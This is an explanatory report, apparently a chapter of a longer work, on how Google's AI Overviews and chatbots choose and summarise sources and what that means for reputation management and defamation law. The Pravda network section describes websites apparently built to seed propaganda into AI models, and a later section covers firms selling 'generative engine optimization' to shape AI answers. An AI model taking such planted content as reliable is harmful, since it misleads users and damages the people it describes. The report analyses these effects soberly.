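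The experiment shows only that the Süddeutsche Zeitung kept some of its existing subscribers, not that fear of fakes brings in new ones, although Nieman Lab suggested that trusted outlets might "win over subscribers". Since even a newspaper that helped to break the Panama Papers story can't yet show that effect, a small site has little reason to count on it.

A small site can gain credibility from others, for example when a well-known newspaper cites its reporting or an independent rater approves it. A site's reputation can also be sold. If readers increasingly choose sources by name, an old and respected name becomes worth more to any owner, including a company like Clickout Media that buys a football magazine's site to advertise casinos.

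## AI answers about people and companies

To produce an AI answer, software picks a few pages and condenses them into a short text, so readers don't choose the source as they do when they turn to a trusted newspaper. Google puts its version, AI Overviews, above the ordinary links, so a reputation firm can arrange all ten links for a client's name and still not control the first thing people read.

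### From a query to a written answer

Google's system first determines whether to show an AI overview. If it does, a customized version of Gemini, Google's language model, works with the ranking software to retrieve pages from the search index, select the ones that seem useful, and write a summary with links to them as evidence. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found a median of eight links per overview. Chatbots do much the same when they search the web, but they can also answer from what they learned in training.

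Suppression works because people rarely read past the first few links, but an AI overview can draw on pages ranked much lower. Suppose a firm has pushed a newspaper report about a fine against the roofer Owen Tarrow down to eleventh place. A customer who asks Google whether Tarrow is reliable will probably never open the second results page. Google's AI overview may still use the report, and could mention the fine in its first sentence, at the top of the first page.

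A page that hardly anyone reads can also shape an answer if it seems to fit the question. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found an example in December 2025. Hours before Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to box, Google's overview named Paul as the winner. Only one of the several pages it cited, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account, reported that result.

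### How often overviews appear

| Queries | Audit | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Representative real searches | Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% |
| "What is the politician [name] known for?" | Grossman and colleagues | 93.8% |
| Trending searches | Grossman and colleagues | 8.1% |
| Trending searches | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |
| Trending searches phrased as questions | Xu and colleagues | 64.7% |
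| Trending searches of two words | Xu and colleagues | 3.4% |

The figures differ so much mainly because the queries differ. Google shows far more overviews for questions than for a few keywords, and fewer for fast-moving news. The figure for politicians comes from full questions, so we can't use it to judge searches for a name alone. Most names are two words long, and two-word trending searches rarely produced an overview. But half of the trending searches were about sport, so they are a poor guide to searches for a roofer. Neither audit tested the names of private people.

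Google is showing AI overviews more often. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, sent Google the same 11,372 queries in 2024 and 2025. The share that produced an overview in the United States rose from 42% to 67%. For queries about Covid-19, the share across the countries they compared rose from 1% to 66%, which suggests Google can switch overviews on or off for a whole subject.

### Sources from beyond the first page

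Grossman and colleagues compared the pages behind each overview with the ordinary first page for the same query. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number of different pages on either. It averaged 0.18. Overviews had 9.24 sources on average and first pages had 8.75 links, so a typical pair shared about 2.7 pages:

2.7 / (9.24 + 8.75 − 2.7) ≈ 0.18

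Six or seven of the nine pages behind a typical overview were therefore missing from the first page of results.

Xu and colleagues report a much larger overlap, with only 29.8% of the cited domains missing from the first page. But they matched whole sites instead of pages, and they counted about 32 links per results page, including social media posts. Only 48% of the cited domains appeared among the first ten links. The two audits are therefore fairly consistent in finding that about half or more of an overview's material comes from outside the ten links that reputation firms try to fill.

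Both audits show that an overview can include a web page that isn't on the first page of search results. Neither recorded how far down those pages ranked, so they don't show how often overviews include web pages from the third page of results.

Studies disagree on whether overviews help or hurt lesser-known sites. Grossman and colleagues found that the thousand most popular sites supplied the top source for 40.0% of overviews, compared with 52.7% of ordinary results pages. Aral and colleagues found the opposite, with AI answers linking more often to the top thousand sites and less often to smaller ones. Aral and colleagues searched from 243 countries and used a different popularity ranking, while Grossman and colleagues searched mainly as if from a phone in Newark, New Jersey. The counting method also matters, since the gap Grossman and colleagues found shrank to 1.3 percentage points when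 they counted every source instead of only the top one.

Aral and colleagues also found that the text of AI answers varied less than the text of ordinary results in every subject they examined. To check whether style explained the difference, they had a model paraphrase a quarter of the results, and the difference remained. They could not tell from this measure whether the missing variety was useful. Variety could matter a good deal in a search for a person, because a list of links can put a customer's complaint next to a flattering profile and let the reader weigh them. An AI overview may merge the two into a single verdict or leave one out.

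### Credible sources and unsupported claims

Xu and colleagues scored the cited sites for credibility from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.00, The New York Times at 0.86 and Facebook at 0.41. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, and the links on the whole first page averaged 0.61. However, half of those first-page links led to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with 14% of the overviews' links. Most people click near the top of the page, where the first three ordinary links scored 0.75, slightly higher than the 0.74 for the overviews' sources.

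Other audits are less favorable to overviews. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers cited fewer highly credible sources and more poor ones than ordinary results did. In searches about politicians, Grossman and colleagues rated 11.4% of the overviews' sources as questionable, only slightly more than the 10.6% for ordinary results. The audits used different queries, and their results depend on how many ordinary links are compared. Overviews do not seem much better or worse than the links people are most likely to click.

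An AI summary can be inaccurate even when it cites a good source. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the pages the overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, at least one page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another about the remaining 1.4%. People rechecked 100 of the model's classifications and agreed with 98.

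The average overview contained about 13 claims, of which 11%, or one or two, were unsupported, though 42% of overviews had no unsupported claims.

An unsupported claim can still be true. The researchers did not read the social media posts and videos that some overviews cited. If those posts and videos supported every claim the other cited pages did not, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had changed by the time the researchers checked them. A claim can also match its source and still be false, as the boxing result was. Some cited pages may themselves be AI-generated, as some were in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of chatbots.

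### Links and trust

People could catch many of these errors by opening the links, but the largest experiment on trust in AI search suggests that links reassure readers whether or not the links work. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text from Google's overviews, but six randomly assigned groups saw it presented differently. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

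| How the answer differed from a plain AI answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Came with links to sources | +0.09 |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 |
| Came with a rating of how many users found it helpful | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Came with an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Had colored highlighting to show which statements were uncertain | −0.16 |

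To test the effect of bad links, Li and Aral used seven of the nine answers. For each person in the links group, they chose three of the seven at random and replaced one link in each with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Participants spent about six seconds longer on a page when it had links, but even those who had a bad link in their first answer, when people were paying most attention, did not become significantly more suspicious.

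These effects are small for a seven-point scale. The experiment shows that a link can make an answer more convincing to people who have not checked it. It does not show that links make people believe false answers, because the researchers changed the links but not the text. The other links in each answer also still worked. The experiment took place in March and April 2024, when many participants had little experience of AI search, and none of the questions concerned a person or company.

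The highlighting worked better as a warning than the Cornell researchers' banner because it marked particular statements. People's trust was 0.34 points lower when they saw only orange highlighting on uncertain statements than when they also saw green highlighting on well-supported ones.

### The journalist and the Bulgarian content farm

Nicolas Kayser-Bril is a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. He searches for his own name most mornings. On 23 August 2025 he found a profile of himself on ArchZine, an online magazine he had never heard of. It had his photograph, an accurate biography and an email address in his name. Automatically generated articles, from invented news to horoscopes, appeared beneath it under his byline.

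In *An AI slop farm stole my identity*, Kayser-Bril (2025) reports that Google News picked up the slop farm's articles. Muck Rack, a site that automatically compiles journalists' profiles, then added them to his page. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it described him as working for a Bulgarian content farm.

He thinks anyone who looked at ArchZine would have dismissed it immediately. Muck Rack's software did not flag the horoscopes as unlikely work for an investigative reporter. By the time the claim reached ChatGPT, it was in a professional directory as well as an obscure magazine, so it appeared to have a second source.

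The case rests on the journalist's own account, and ChatGPT may have found ArchZine directly instead of through Muck Rack. Nobody had set out to damage his reputation; he assumes ArchZine wanted a real journalist's name so that Google News would treat it as a news site. ArchZine had also used the identities of another French investigative journalist and eight influencers, including a chef and a hairdresser.

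Getting the articles taken down was slow. ArchZine's owner, a small Bulgarian company, ignored his email. Bing removed the articles from its results, but Google refused because the page was "obviously related" to his current job, and asked him to prove that he did not work there. Berlin's data protection authority forwarded his complaint to its Bulgarian counterpart, and two months later he had heard nothing. He then paid lawyers in Paris to write to ArchZine's French office about the criminal penalties for identity theft, and the magazine replaced his name on the profile with a lawyer's. The legal fees came to about two weeks' pay at the minimum wage.

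### The Pravda network

ArchZine got into ChatGPT's answers by accident, but other publishers may be trying to do so deliberately. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but attract few human readers, so researchers suspect that the articles are meant for AI models.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories that it knew the network had spread, asking about each story in three ways. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of the 450 answers. The test covered only those stories, and some prompts were deliberately leading or asked for propaganda outright. The figure therefore doesn't show that Russia has corrupted chatbots in general, though it has been widely cited as evidence of that. Only 56 answers linked to the network's articles, so many of the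 falsehoods may have come from elsewhere.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested the idea again later in 2025, in a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the information was doubtful. Most of the references appeared in answers to questions that fell into data voids, and the researchers saw little sign of successful manipulation.

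No test has shown that flooding the web with pages changes chatbots' answers about well-covered events. But a private person's name is often a data void, a search term with few relevant results, which makes it an easier target than a well-covered subject such as the war in Ukraine.

### Whether suppression still works

Some reputation firms now tell customers that pushing pages down in search results no longer works, because AI answers can draw on pages that people don't scroll down to. They offer to improve the AI answers instead, under names such as generative engine optimization. Because they sell this new service, they have a financial interest in saying that the old one no longer works.

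The audits only partly support the firms' diagnosis. An overview can still draw on a hostile article that has dropped off the first page, so suppression gives less protection than it used to. But almost half of the domains that overviews cite also appear among the first ten links. A firm that fills those places with its own pages will therefore supply much of the material that overviews draw on, as well as what people see in the results, so most of the older methods should still help.

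There is less independent support for the new service. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same moment, the two overviews' source lists had a similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for ordinary results. Trivial edits to the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", altered the overviews' sources further. The similarity between overviews and the Gemini chatbot was 0.11, lower than that between either of them and ordinary search. A firm that gets a client into one may therefore not have got the client into the other, and a screenshot of one flattering answer is poor evidence of success.

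Publishers' own decisions may matter more than anything a firm does. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 major publishers, including The New York Times, the BBC and Reuters, because they had blocked Google's AI crawler. An investigation by one of these publishers could rank first in a search for an executive's name and still be missing from the pages Gemini uses for its answer, while a profile on a university's site could be included. Gemini's answer may still include the investigation's findings if they appeared in its training data or in other outlets. The block is not meant to affect AI Overviews, but they also cited publishers that blocked the crawler less often than ordinary search did.

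Wikipedia remains valuable to the reputation trade in either case. It was the second most cited site, after YouTube, in the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected. An edit that survives on Wikipedia can influence the overview as well as the article's readers.

### Correcting a false answer

The source of the error determines whom to approach. A publisher can correct a cited page that is wrong, and later answers may improve. If the model generated the false claim itself, only the company that runs it can help. Dated screenshots with the exact wording of the query are worth saving before complaining, because answers change from one search to the next.

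On 20 January 2026, a Google search for the name of one of two Munich publishing companies with the German word for "fraud scheme" produced an AI overview that described the company as known for disreputable business practices and accused it of trapping customers in subscriptions. The overview also linked it to other named companies, although none of the cited pages contained that link. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the two companies sent Google a formal legal letter on 2 February. Google could not process it through its complaints address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations.

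On 28 May a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement, because Google's software had composed it and only Google could change how the software worked. German courts are lenient with ordinary search engines because people need them to use the internet, but the judges saw no such need for overviews. They also pointed out that when a claim appears only in an overview, its victim has nobody else to sue.

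Google argued that the AI label and the links warned readers to check the answer themselves. The court replied that a casual reader has no reason to check an answer that looks complete. Li and Aral's experiment gives the court's view some support.

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google said in June it would appeal. Other German cases have had different outcomes. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview but rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons, because it did not find the overview false when read in full. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds that the Munich court and the court in another recent case took different approaches. Both started from the principle that a company is liable for AI output that people would understand as its own statement.

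Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes an early US case in which the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 over a false answer from ChatGPT. He lost in 2025, partly because the journalist who received the answer had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and did not believe the answer. That reasoning may not protect Google as well, since its AI overviews appear to people who never chose to use a chatbot. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. It says customers left after they read a false AI statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

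Two more American suits against Google got past early attempts to stop them in 2026:

- Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is seeking $15 million over false statements by Google's AI tools. A Delaware court refused to dismiss his case on 24 July, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).
- James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says that overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September.

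Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene alleges the false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. One overview cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but he says the article didn't mention one. The software had probably confused him with Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer in the same story. Keene has not yet proved his claims in court.

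American public figures must also prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is hard to apply to software that writes a new answer each time. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines a theory in Starbuck's suit that would use a chatbot's own output as evidence against its maker, Google. Such evidence is weak because a chatbot that can invent accusations against Starbuck could also invent them against Google. Repeated complaints that the company ignored would be better evidence of what it knew.

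A private person like Tarrow would usually have to prove only negligence, but would still need to pay for a lawsuit. If the overview accurately reported his fine, defamation law would give him no remedy.
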